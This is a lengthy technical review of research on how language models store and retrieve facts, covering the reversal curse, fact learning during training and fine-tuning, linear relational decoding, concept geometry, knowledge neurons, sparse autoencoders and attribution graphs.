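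The analysis by Jeon and colleagues fits this conclusion, although it stresses what the two word orders share. They studied masked diffusion models, which write text by filling in blanks in any order. In a one-layer version, one number measures how strongly the word B, in any position, leads the model to predict the word A. Training on "A is B" with A blanked out raises this number, and the model can use it again for "B is ___". A second number measures how strongly A leads the model to predict B, and it rises when B is blanked out, so one sentence can train both directions, but only by changing two separate numbers.

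Ma and colleagues found a remedy that keeps ordinary next-token training and never states the reverse fact. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 invented couples. They supplemented statements that Alice's husband is Bob with seemingly empty sentences, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". Accuracy on "The wife of Bob is" rose from zero to about 50%. The added sentences make Alice the word to predict, with "Alice's husband" standing in for Bob, so they seem to supply the signal that Coda-Forno and colleagues found necessary.

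The remedy is fragile. Accuracy was close to 100% for one-token names but only 10% for three-token names. The model also tended to learn a shortcut, answering that Bob's wife is Bob.

A semantic network has one link between the Space Needle and Seattle, and a search can follow it from either end. In language models, each direction seems to need its own training signal and its own entry, which fits Lu and colleagues' capacity results. Current models no longer show the complete failure seen in 2023. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, GPT-5 recalled most of the facts it had encoded even when the question reversed the original order. Large training sets probably state many facts in both orders, which would hide the asymmetry without removing its cause.

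### How recall develops during training

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed small models through training on invented biographies and tested them on wordings they had not seen. The models learned in three phases. They first learned which answers are common for each kind of question, for example that a sentence about a birthplace ends in a city. Their performance then plateaued, no better than that of a model that knows these general patterns but nothing about any individual. They began to learn who was born where only after this plateau, whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people. The plateau corresponds to the intermediate stage in Nichani and colleagues' theorem.

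Zucchet and colleagues attribute the plateau to attention. For the model to store a birthplace under a name, backpropagation has to carry the error in predicting the city back to the name's tokens. Until attention links the two positions, much of that error goes to irrelevant words. The researchers tested this by training a new model from scratch while imposing attention patterns saved from an earlier model's training. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Patterns from very early in training were worse than untrained ones, apparently because they gave more weight to words such as "born in" than to the name.

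The experiment shows that a model can be slower to store facts when it lacks a route for passing information along. That route need not be attention, since networks that use other means went through the same three phases. As the models began to recall facts about people in the training text, they also began to give confident wrong answers about people they had never seen.

In real text, a few people are mentioned often and most are mentioned rarely. Zucchet and colleagues imitated this by making a person's frequency proportional to 1/*r*^α, where *r* is the person's rank. With α = 0 everyone appears equally often, and with α = 0.7 the thousandth person appears about 126 times less often than the first. Uneven frequencies shortened the plateau, most when α was between 0.6 and 0.8, because the model could form the attention route on the frequent people and then use it for the others. But the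 model then took longest to learn about the rarest people. Training on a small group first and then switching to the whole population worked better than any fixed distribution.

Outside such experiments, frequency is hard to separate from variety, because famous people are usually the subject of more texts and more varied ones. The models that went through single biographies 1,350 times show that repetition alone is not enough. Limited variety may also explain part of the gap that Calderon and colleagues found between storage and recall. The gap was widest for facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages, and a model could pass the storage test by reciting the page. If such facts appear in few wordings, the model may have stored them under keys that a short question does not provide.

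Zucchet and colleagues' standard model had 44 million parameters outside the embedding table and was trained only on biographies. The length of its plateau cannot be applied to a model that learns grammar, code and facts at the same time. The researchers only speculate that natural text produces similar transitions.

Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, studied a larger model trained on real text. They tested 40 training snapshots and the final version of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 160 facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in. The model first reached 80% accuracy on places after about 100 billion tokens of training, but on people's names only after about 290 billion. The right name was usually among the model's ten most probable answers well before the model reliably ranked it first. Names probably took longer because there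 are many more well-known people than places to choose from.

For each answer, the researchers traced which attention heads and feed-forward layers contributed to it. The number of active heads grew during training from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. Some heads contributed to nearly all text, and others only to the answers of particular facts. From one snapshot to the next, a general head had a 95% chance of keeping its role, while a head specific to certain answers had only a 48% chance. The way a model retrieves a fact can therefore change during training even if its answer stays the same.

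Feed-forward layers changed less than attention heads, and most contributed to all kinds of text throughout training. This is weak evidence that the facts themselves stay in place, because Hakimi and colleagues treated each layer, with its thousands of neurons, as a single component. Individual neurons could have changed roles while the layer looked general and stable. They also applied a stricter threshold to feed-forward layers than to heads.

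### Facts added by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is a common way to teach a model new facts, but it can damage what the model already knows. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a model on biographies of new people, its recall of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the training data only partly prevented this. McClelland and Rogers described the same interference in Rumelhart's much smaller network.

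The attention patterns hardly changed during the collapse, and a network with one hidden layer and no attention behaved in much the same way. Zucchet and colleagues infer from this that the new facts overwrote associations in the feed-forward layers. This is plausible, but stable attention patterns show only that the model still attended to the same tokens. The matrices that determine what attention passes on could also have changed.

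A model may learn a fact through fine-tuning but fail to combine it with other facts. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on real biomedical and academic facts that the models had not known, such as that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. After training, the models correctly answered at least 97% of questions about single facts, but only 5 to 18% of questions that combined two facts, such as which drug targets genes expressed in the embryo.

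To find out whether the necessary information was present, Dai and colleagues copied the vector at the starting entity's name, here "embryo", from one layer into another layer while the model processed the same question. This adds no new information and only makes existing information available earlier or later. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the results on biomedical questions were as follows:

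| Condition | Correct two-step answers |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 12.4% |
| Vector from an unrelated fact copied in | 19.4% |
| Prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning | 39.0% |
| The question's own vector moved to the most effective layer | 50.4% |

Moving a vector from an early or late layer to a middle one was most effective. Dai and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning stores new facts where the model can use them to answer a direct question, but where the middle layers, which combine facts, cannot use them. Once the model answers the single questions correctly, the error is close to zero, so further training changes little.

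The 50.4% is an upper bound, since the researchers chose the layers based on which moves worked. The gain from an unrelated vector suggests that part of the improvement comes from the disturbance itself. About half of the questions remained wrong even with the best move, so misplaced information cannot be the whole explanation.

A change to the training procedure supports their account without requiring such a choice for each question. During fine-tuning, Dai and colleagues rewarded the model for making the entity's vector in a middle layer resemble its vector in a later one. Two-step accuracy nearly doubled in two Qwen models and rose by about a fifth in two Llama models, while recall of the single facts stayed the same. These were pretrained models learning real facts, so the result is a better guide to ordinary fine-tuning than experiments on small models trained from scratch, although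 the new facts were still short, uniform questions and answers.

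## How related terms are arranged inside a model

A language model represents each term as a vector, and the distances and directions between vectors can carry information, whereas in a semantic network only the links between nodes do. Training could place related terms in related positions, or it could in principle give Paris and Rome unrelated vectors and keep everything about them in a separate lookup table, as a linear associative memory does. Most of the evidence about these positions is correlational, because it comes from reading activations without changing them.

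### From word offsets to linear maps

Programs that give each word one fixed vector are older than the transformer. The best known, word2vec from 2013, sets a word's vector according to the words that appear near it in text. It became famous for analogies such as

king − man + woman ≈ queen.

The offset between the word vectors for "man" and "woman" seemed to be the same as the offset between "king" and "queen", as if a relation had the same offset whichever word it started from. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) cites a theoretical explanation: word vectors have to form such parallelograms if attributes such as gender influence which words occur together.

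The analogies are less impressive than they look. The usual test excludes the three input words as answers, and without this rule the closest word to the result is often "king". Offsets also can't represent a relation in which many subjects share an object. Adding the same offset to the vectors of two trumpeters doesn't change the distance between them, so the results can't both equal the vector for "trumpet".

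Multiplying by a matrix can remove such differences. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, therefore tested whether a language model gets from a subject to an object approximately by the formula

o ≈ β W s + b

Here s is the vector at the subject's last token in one of the earlier or middle layers, and o is the final vector from which the model predicts the next word. W and b are specific to the relation. The researchers calculated W without training, by measuring how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly and averaging the results over eight examples. These averages underestimate the real change, so the factor β corrects for this. β was 2.25 for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

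The test covered 47 relations and only facts that the model got right. For 48% of the relations, the formula gave the same answer as the full model for most subjects. Agreement was 93% for adjectives and their superlatives, 84% for countries and their capitals, 78% for athletes and their sports, and 41% for people and their occupations. An offset without the matrix did much worse. The full formula also did much worse when the researchers applied it to the subject's vector from the embedding table. This suggests that the early layers add facts about the subject before later layers use them.

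No linear method exceeded 6% for companies and their chief executives, although GPT-J could name dozens of these executives. The clearest failures were relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that a single layer cannot encode so many possible answers linearly, and that the model uses a more complicated procedure across several layers.

Where the formula works, it can show what a vector contains even when the model outputs something else. The researchers gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and had it complete the sentence a third time. GPT-J output the true answer for only 2% of these prompts, but the formula recovered the true answer from the subject's vector for 54%.

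### What the maps extract

In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested whether a separate matrix for each relation acts like a labelled link between terms. They applied each relation's matrix to the subjects of all the other relations. A matrix fitted to the gender typically associated with occupations worked about as well for the genders associated with university degrees and character traits. Matrices for different relations that end in a country were also partly interchangeable. The researchers conclude that the matrices extract general properties, such as gender or country, rather than particular relations. A matrix that extracts only "city" could not distinguish where Boeing was founded from where it has its head office.

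This overlap helps explain why the maps could be compressed so far. Stored separately, the 47 matrices contain about 788 million numbers, but a shared structure with fewer than a million gave more accurate answers. The compressed maps performed much worse on subjects left out of training. In a larger collection of 79 relations, they were right 42% of the time, compared with 30% for always guessing the relation's most common answer.

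In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) examined why a linear map works for some relations and fails for others. On OLMo-3-7B, another open model, the map agreed with the model for 87.5% of capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers. They built a linear readout from prompts like "France is known for", which mention no particular relation, and recorded how highly it ranked the model's answer to a specific question. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated at 0.74 with how well each relation's own map worked.

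This evidence suggests that the map for capitals works largely because the vector for "France" already strongly encodes Paris, while few vectors for people's names do the same for their fathers. The correlation was weaker in six other models, at 0.43 to 0.69. In one of them, Qwen3 8B, decoding the subject's vector without a fitted map predicted success even better.

Rohweder and colleagues also tested what each term of the formula contributes. For 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, they combined the b for capitals with the βWs for largest cities. This hybrid gave the correct capital for 12 countries, as many as the original formula, while b alone gave none. In this small sample, b determined which relation the answer belonged to, and βWs supplied the country-specific information.

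All these scores count only the first token of an answer, which can make a map look more accurate than it is. When asked which university a person attended, OLMo gave "University" as the first token for 54 of 91 people, so a map could agree with the model without identifying a university. A map for the gender of a first name can also score well by chance, because it has only two answers to choose from. Names shared with something else can make a map look less accurate. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the readout's top result was the beginning of "whistleblowing", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for its work in that area.

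Linear maps can also reproduce a model's mistakes. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict from a sentence's vector how a model would answer a question about the sentence, such as what tense it is in. On tense, the probes matched Llama 3.1 8B's answers almost perfectly and those of the smaller Gemma 2 2B less well. Results varied with the layer and the wording of the question. Llama was poor at telling subjective statements from objective ones, but probes on its middle layers approximately predicted its wrong answers.

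These findings fit the mechanism that Ravfogel and colleagues found in small models, in which a subject's vector is the sum of vectors for its attributes. The researchers also trained linear maps on pretrained models, directly from the subject's vector to the output vector for the answer's first token. On facts compiled by people, the maps were right 53 to 55% of the time in the best layer, about three-quarters of the way through each model. Always guessing the most common answer would have been right 14 to 18% of the time. A linear map can therefore partly recover the attributes from the subject's vector, but the evidence in pretrained models is only correlational.

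### Categories within categories

The "is a" links of a semantic network have a proposed geometric counterpart too. Kiho Park and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a concept's vector should change one thing at a time. Moving a model's activation from "bird" towards "fish" should change the kind of animal without making it any less likely to be an animal. This works if the vector for the narrower concept is the vector for the broader one plus a refinement at right angles to it:

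v(bird) = v(animal) + r(bird), where v(animal) · r(bird) = 0

Suppose that "animal" is (2, 0), "bird" is (2, 1) and "fish" is (2, −1). The step from "bird" to "fish" is (0, −2), which is perpendicular to "animal", so "bird" and "fish" have the same dot product with "animal", 4. Any later part of the model that reads the animal direction will respond equally to both terms, which would let them inherit the properties of "animal" without the model having to follow a link from one term to another.

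Park and colleagues tested the idea on categories from WordNet and found approximately this arrangement in the vectors that models use to score output tokens. But almost any two vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so near-orthogonality is weak evidence by itself. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the method also requires every concept to be a single token, which rules out facts such as Babe Ruth being a baseball player.

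Nava and Wyart offer an explanation that needs no special mechanism for hierarchies. Words that are close in WordNet tend to occur together, so "tree" appears near "plant" more often than near "organism". Four words are enough to see what follows. Suppose that the strength of association is 1 for a word with itself, 0.5 for two plants or two animals, and 0.2 for a plant and an animal:

| | flower | tree | bird | fish |
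|---|---|---|---|---|
| **flower** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **tree** | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **bird** | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **fish** | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The vector (1, 1, −1, −1) represents the distinction between plants and animals. Multiplying the table by this vector scales it by 1.1. For example, the row for "flower" gives 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.1. The vector for the distinction between flowers and trees, (1, −1, 0, 0), is scaled by only 0.5. Vectors that a matrix only scales are its eigenvectors, and the scaling factors are its eigenvalues. The broad distinction has the larger eigenvalue here because members of the same branch occur together more often than members of different branches.

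Word2vec keeps the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, so broad distinctions account for most of the variation between word vectors. Nava and Wyart prove that the splits appear from coarse to fine for regular trees in which association weakens with distance. They found the same pattern in word2vec and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B. The statistics of word pairs can produce this geometry. Similarly, O'Connor and colleagues' network behaved like a tree although its design included no hierarchy.

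To show that a model uses the geometry as a hierarchy, researchers would have to change the geometry and see how the model's output changes. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* distinguishes between recovering or steering a word's parent category and a stronger test, which checks whether an edit fits the rest of the hierarchy. For example, if an edit makes a model call a canary a fish, the model should also start to say it has gills.

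Broad distinctions also come first during learning. Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli explained this mathematically for networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity. As Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) recount in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, such a network learns associations as a set of separate patterns like the two eigenvectors above. The strength *a* with which it has learned a pattern is the product of a weight in the first layer and one in the second. If the two start out equal, training changes their product at the rate

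d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*)

where *s* is the pattern's strength in the data. Growth is slow at first because *a* is close to zero, then speeds up, and stops when *a* reaches *s*. The early growth is exponential at a rate of 2*s*, so the time needed is roughly proportional to 1/*s*. With the numbers in the example, the network would learn to separate plants from animals about twice as fast as flowers from trees. With only one layer of weights, the rate would be *s* − *a*, and both patterns would be half learned at the same time.

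### Properties that come in degrees

Places and dates can vary continuously, so researchers use a linear probe that predicts a number. For latitude, the probe has the form

latitude ≈ w · x + *c*

where x is a city's vector. The training procedure chooses w and *c* using some cities, and the test is whether the formula works for others. If it does, one direction in the model's activations runs roughly from south to north. A year can be read from a vector in the same way.

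Co-occurrence could again explain the arrangement. Nava and Wyart cite theoretical work in which continuous attributes that influence co-occurrence make word vectors form smooth shapes, such as a circle for months and a map for cities. If texts mention neighbouring cities together, counting which words appear together can produce a rough map. Finding such a map in a language model would not show that the model uses it to work out distances.

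Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) tested such scales more broadly in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, comparing two of Meta's Llama models with a survey of 1,750 people in the United States. Respondents rated 360 words, such as "army" and "city", on 32 scales, such as soft to hard and beautiful to ugly. An average of 24 people rated each word on each scale.

For each word, the researchers averaged a model's activations over four short prompts, including "Tell me about" followed by the word. They built each scale from ten pairs of opposites. For each pair, they subtracted one word's vector from the other's, such as "bad" from "good", and then averaged the ten differences. They treated a word's position along the resulting direction as the model's equivalent of a human rating.

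The correlation between these positions and the human ratings was above 0.3 for every scale and above 0.8 for the best ones. It was slightly higher in the model with 3 billion parameters than in the one with 70 billion. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 gave similar results.

The scales were also related to one another as they are for people. The top three directions accounted for more than 45% of the variation among the 32 scale vectors in the small Llama model and more than 33% in the large one, compared with about 9% if the scales had been independent. These directions defined a space similar to that of the top three in the survey, where the most important dimension runs from bad to good.

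Changing a word's position on one scale affected its position on others. The researchers added a scale's direction, scaled to a third of the activations' length, to the activations at a word, then asked the model to choose between the two ends of another scale. For example, pushing "piano" towards beautiful made the model more likely to call it soft. These side effects varied in size with the angle between the two scales. The model's choices therefore depend on these directions, although adding them affected the large model far less than the small one.

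### Readable patterns and used ones

Suppose the fifth number in a residual-stream vector always equals a city's latitude, but every later layer multiplies it by zero. A probe would read the latitude perfectly, yet changing that number would never affect the output.

A probe may also learn the property itself instead of reading it from the model. A probe on a model of width 4,096 has more than 4,000 adjustable weights, usually enough to fit any numbers assigned to a few thousand cities, even random ones. Testing on cities left out of the probe's training guards against this, but it only shows that the information is present in the model.

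Hernandez and colleagues went further and ran their formula backwards. To make GPT-J say that Miles Davis plays the guitar instead of the trumpet, they took the final vector o′ from a guitarist and calculated how the subject's vector would have to change:

Δs = W⁺(o′ − o)

where W⁺ is an approximate inverse of W that keeps only its strongest directions. Adding Δs at the subject's last token produced the intended answer about 81% of the time on average, and generally did about as well as substituting the guitarist's own vector. The directions in W therefore affect what the model says.

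The successful edits don't show that the model computes its answers with the formula. For almost every relation, the edits succeeded more often than the formula predicted the model's normal answers. For people's occupations, the edits succeeded 55% of the time, while the formula matched the model's normal answers 41% of the time. An edit can succeed even where a linear map describes the usual computation poorly, because it only needs to push the vector far enough towards another answer.

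### Facts stored as positions

Co-occurrence in ordinary text is full of regularities, so it is no surprise that related words end up close together. Noroozizadeh and colleagues studied what happens when the training data consists of arbitrary pairs. Their models had to memorise which nodes of a graph are neighbours, and the researchers compare two ways of doing this. If Φ(u) is the vector for node u, the model's score for v as a neighbour of u could be either of these:

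| Type of memory | Score | Where the pairs are stored |
|---|---|---|
| Associative | Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v) | In the matrix W, between arbitrary vectors |
| Geometric | Φ(u) · Φ(v) | In the positions of the vectors |

An associative memory returns only pairs that appeared in training. In a geometric memory, neighbouring nodes have similar vectors, so a node's vector is also fairly similar to those of its neighbours' neighbours. The positions of the vectors therefore contain information about nodes that never appeared together in training.

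The test used a path-star graph, in which many paths leave one central node and never meet again. The models learned all the pairs of neighbouring nodes. For 75% of the paths, they also learned to name the first node after the centre when given the last node on the path. The researchers then asked about the other paths, which the models had learned only as separate pairs.

A transformer answered up to 100% of these questions correctly, on graphs with as many as 50,000 nodes and paths of up to ten steps. With n lines, a random guess would be right one time in n. Mamba, which doesn't use attention, also succeeded. In earlier research that put the graph in the prompt instead of the weights, models trained to predict the next token failed even on small graphs.

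With an associative memory, the model would have to look up the previous station repeatedly within a single prediction, and training gives no feedback on the intermediate steps. A chain with one wrong lookup scores as badly as one that is entirely wrong, so the model can't learn the solution gradually. When the researchers froze the vectors at random values, which forces the model to use lookups, it failed.

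The model succeeded because training had clustered the vectors of stations on the same line. It only had to find the neighbour of the centre whose vector was closest to the last station's, which replaced a search of up to ten steps with a single comparison.

Training on each pair in both directions was important for large graphs because of the reversal curse, but smaller graphs may not need it. The path questions always ran in one direction, though. Web text may state an obscure fact in only one order, so the main experiments had better conditions for forming such clusters than ordinary training does.

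Noroozizadeh and colleagues then ruled out the obvious reasons for a model to prefer positions to lookups:

| Possible reason | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Training rewards finding paths | The clusters also formed when the models learned only neighbouring pairs |
| The model has no room for lookups | On small graphs, the same networks could store every pair with frozen random vectors |
| Lookups are harder to learn | On a tiny graph, lookups took 2 training steps and the geometry about 100 |
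| Positions are more compact | For graphs with few links per node, lookups need at most twice as much information |

The eigenvectors from the plant and animal example offer part of an explanation. If a matrix A has a 1 for each pair of neighbours and a 0 elsewhere, then A² counts the two-step routes between any two nodes, and A⁵ counts the five-step routes. Raising a matrix to the fifth power also raises its eigenvalues to the fifth power, so eigenvalues of 1.1 and 0.5 would become about 1.6 and 0.03. The strongest patterns among direct neighbours therefore dominate the long-range structure, and a memory that favours these patterns captures connections across many steps.

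Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that in the simplest network they studied, which had only a table of vectors, training favoured the strongest patterns even when nothing limited the vectors' width. The result was tidier than in a transformer, so they conjecture that transformers mix geometric memory with lookups. They leave open why a transformer moves towards a geometric memory after it has found a working set of lookups.

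These results come from symbolic tasks in which each node is a single token and the links are the only facts. Evidence is mixed on whether language models combine facts this way without writing out intermediate steps, and the models that Dai and colleagues fine-tuned mostly failed to do so. Noroozizadeh and colleagues consider the associative view sufficient for facts that do not depend on each other, such as a list of capitals.

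A model's mistakes might indicate which kind of memory it uses. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained small models that were too narrow for all their facts, 78 to 84% of the errors were other attributes of the right subject, the equivalent of giving someone's birthplace when asked for their employer. In models with frozen random vectors and similar overall accuracy, only 39% of errors were of this kind. Nobody has yet established whether large language models' false statements follow the same pattern.

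## What single neurons and learned features respond to

The simplest equivalent of a node in a semantic network would be a neuron that is active only when the text is about the Space Needle, or only when the answer depends on the fact that it is in Seattle. Researchers have looked for such neurons by collecting the texts that activate a given neuron and by switching neurons off to see which answers get worse.

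### The texts that activate a neuron

If feed-forward layers work as key-value memories, each neuron's row of W_in should detect a recognisable pattern, and its column of W_out should favour the word that tends to follow that pattern. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) tested both predictions on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They randomly picked ten of the 4,096 neurons in each layer, computed each neuron's activity at every word of the training text, and collected the 25 sentence beginnings that activated it most.

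Graduate students then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25 texts. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and an average of 3.6. Most patterns in layers 1 to 9 were shallow, such as texts ending in the word "substitutes". Most patterns in layers 10 to 16 concerned meaning. For example, one neuron in layer 16 responded to texts about television shows, and one in layer 13 responded to texts that broke off in the middle of a time range.

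To test the second prediction, the researchers scored each neuron's column of W_out against the vocabulary, as the model does with its final vector. They then compared the top-scoring word with the next word in the text that activated the neuron most. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but they matched for up to 3.5% of neurons in the upper layers. Chance would give 0.0004%, so the link is real but rare. Some of the clearest examples were phrases rather than facts. One neuron's top word was "part", which came next in 92% of the 50 texts that activated it most, as in "owing in large part".

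A typical text activated hundreds of neurons in each layer. In at least 68% of cases, the word that a layer's combined output favoured was not the top word of any neuron in that layer. So even where single neurons have readable patterns, the prediction usually comes from the summed output of many neurons.

Top texts can also make a neuron look simpler than it is. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023) describes an experiment on BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks, in which the apparent meanings of single neurons turned out to be an illusion. The experimenters attributed this to quirks in the text collections, annotators' errors and the arrangement of BERT's vectors. Texts with nearby vectors tend to have similar meanings, so the top texts for many directions will seem related.

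### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, started from a fact and searched for the neurons that affect it. They had BERT complete sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and gave each feed-forward neuron a score:

score = w̄ ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα

Here w̄ is the neuron's normal activity and P is the probability of "Dublin". The integral adds up the changes in this probability as α raises the neuron's activity from zero to normal. If nothing else changes, the score equals the probability at normal activity minus the probability at zero activity.

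A neuron could score highly on a single sentence because of the sentence's grammar, so Dai and colleagues used about nine wordings of each fact and kept the neurons that scored highly on most of them. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations. The number of neurons per fact is small partly because they adjusted the cut-off for each relation until the average was between two and five.

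Switching off a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activity raised it by 31%. Switching off neurons chosen by how active they were lowered it by only 1.5%. A fact's neurons also responded more strongly to text that stated the fact than to text that only mentioned its terms. The neurons for Dublin responded strongly to a sentence calling it Ireland's capital and weakly to one calling it Ireland's most iconic destination.

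A 29% reduction leaves most of the probability in place. For example, it would lower a probability of 0.60 to 0.43. When Dai and colleagues rewrote the output weights of these neurons to favour a different answer, the model ranked that answer first for 34% of the facts.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. They tested how BERT chooses between "those horses" and "that horses", and found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". The scores were about as concentrated as those for facts, and the neurons lay in the same upper layers. Switching off the plural neuron made words such as "several" less likely, but also "scattered", which is not plural and only tends to precede plural nouns. The neuron apparently tracks which words occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

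Switching off these neurons changed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices. Niu and colleagues also cite tests by Yao and colleagues in which editing facts by changing knowledge neurons succeeded 2% to 48% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge.

This is a strong objection to the claim that a handful of neurons stores a fact, but a weaker objection to the claim that feed-forward weights store facts. In the efficient memories that Nichani and colleagues constructed, every hidden unit helps store every fact, so switching off four units should lower the right answer's probability somewhat but seldom change the answer. This is roughly what both groups observed. Whether a learned association between "Ireland", "capital" and "Dublin" counts as knowledge depends partly on how knowledge is defined.

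### Attention heads and small groups of neurons

Attention layers can be searched in the same way. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, split the output of each attention head into parts that they treated as neurons. If h is the residual stream and v is the vector that a neuron adds to it, the neuron's score is

log p(answer | h + v) − log p(answer | h)

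They also applied this score to whole layers, using questions with six types of answers. In Llama 7B, the balance between attention and feed-forward layers depended on the type:

| Type of answer | Total score, attention layers | Total score, feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 6.42 | 2.90 |
| Language | 6.28 | 1.74 |
| Month | 5.10 | 3.05 |
| Capital | 5.03 | 4.30 |
| Colour | 3.81 | 4.02 |
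| Number | 2.22 | 5.60 |

Answers that were countries, languages or capitals depended on many of the same attention heads. When Yu and Ananiadou switched off the ten most important heads for one type of answer (about 1% of all heads), the probability of the right answers fell by 48%, compared with 9% for unrelated types. They infer that attention heads store knowledge and group it by meaning, though these heads may only be copying facts stored in other weights.

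Yu and Ananiadou also switched off 300 neurons chosen for each question, 200 in attention layers and 100 in feed-forward layers. This cut the right answer's probability by more than 99% in both Llama 7B and GPT-2 large, while switching off 300 random neurons cut it by 0.14%. By their definition, Llama 7B has about 483,000 neurons, so the 300 chosen were fewer than one in a thousand.

Other neurons do little to promote the answer themselves but activate the ones that do. Switching off 1,000 of these, mostly in shallower layers, lowered the answer's probability by about 95%. Few had an interpretable meaning, so a search for neurons that visibly relate to the answer would miss most of them.

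These results show that a few hundred neurons can be necessary for an answer, but they don't show that those neurons store the fact. In GPT-2, about 28% of the top 300 neurons recurred in more than half of the questions of the same type. Switching off the top neurons may therefore make it hard for the model to name any country, and comparing them with random neurons can't rule this out. A better control would check whether the model can still give the same answer to other questions.

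### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

Most neurons respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, attribute this partly to superposition, which spreads each concept over several neurons. Two neurons and three concepts are enough to see the effect:

| Concept | Activity of neuron 1 | Activity of neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 1 | 0 |
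| Jazz | 0 | 1 |
| Chemistry | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Neuron 2 responds to both jazz and chemistry, which are unrelated topics. Even the combined activity of both neurons is ambiguous, because the pattern (0.6, 0.8) could mean a text about chemistry or one about jazz in Seattle.

A sparse autoencoder resolves such cases by assuming that only a few concepts are present at a time. It is a separate network that turns a vector x from the model into a longer list of feature activities a, and then tries to reconstruct x from them:

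a = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature has its own direction in W_dec, and together these directions form the dictionary. In a common version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction and the second penalises active features, with λ setting the balance. In the example, describing (0.6, 0.8) as 0.6 of Seattle and 0.8 of jazz has a penalty of 1.4λ, whereas describing it as chemistry has a penalty of λ, so the autoencoder will use chemistry. Another version, TopK, keeps only a fixed number of the most active features.

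Researchers choose the size of the dictionary in advance. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) tested dictionaries of about 16,000 and 32,000 features for single layers. Ameisen and colleagues trained dictionaries with up to 30 million features across all the layers of a model. A larger dictionary can cover rarer concepts, but it can also use several features for a concept that a smaller dictionary represents with one.

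The autoencoder's penalty on total feature activity encourages it to split general features into more specific ones. Suppose "Texas" and "law" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and a text about Texan law contains both at full strength. Two separate features would have a total activity of 2, but a single feature of length 1 halfway between them could reconstruct the same vector with an activity of 1.41. If the autoencoder has room for enough features, it may learn one for Texan law and another for Texan sport, and the general Texas feature may stay inactive in both kinds of text. The number of features it learns is therefore a poor estimate of the number of concepts in the language model.

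### From Dallas to Austin

Researchers can also link features into a graph. Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce the output of the feed-forward layers. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones. With the attention patterns held fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features. An attribution graph shows these contributions for one prompt, with nodes for the features and error nodes for the part of the feed-forward output they don't reproduce.

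Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues drew such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for "capital" activated features that make the model more likely to name a capital. Both groups then activated features that make "Austin" a more likely output. The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin that bypassed the Texas features.

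The graph describes the transcoder, which might work differently from the model, so the researchers tested the graph by intervening in the model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model then named other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

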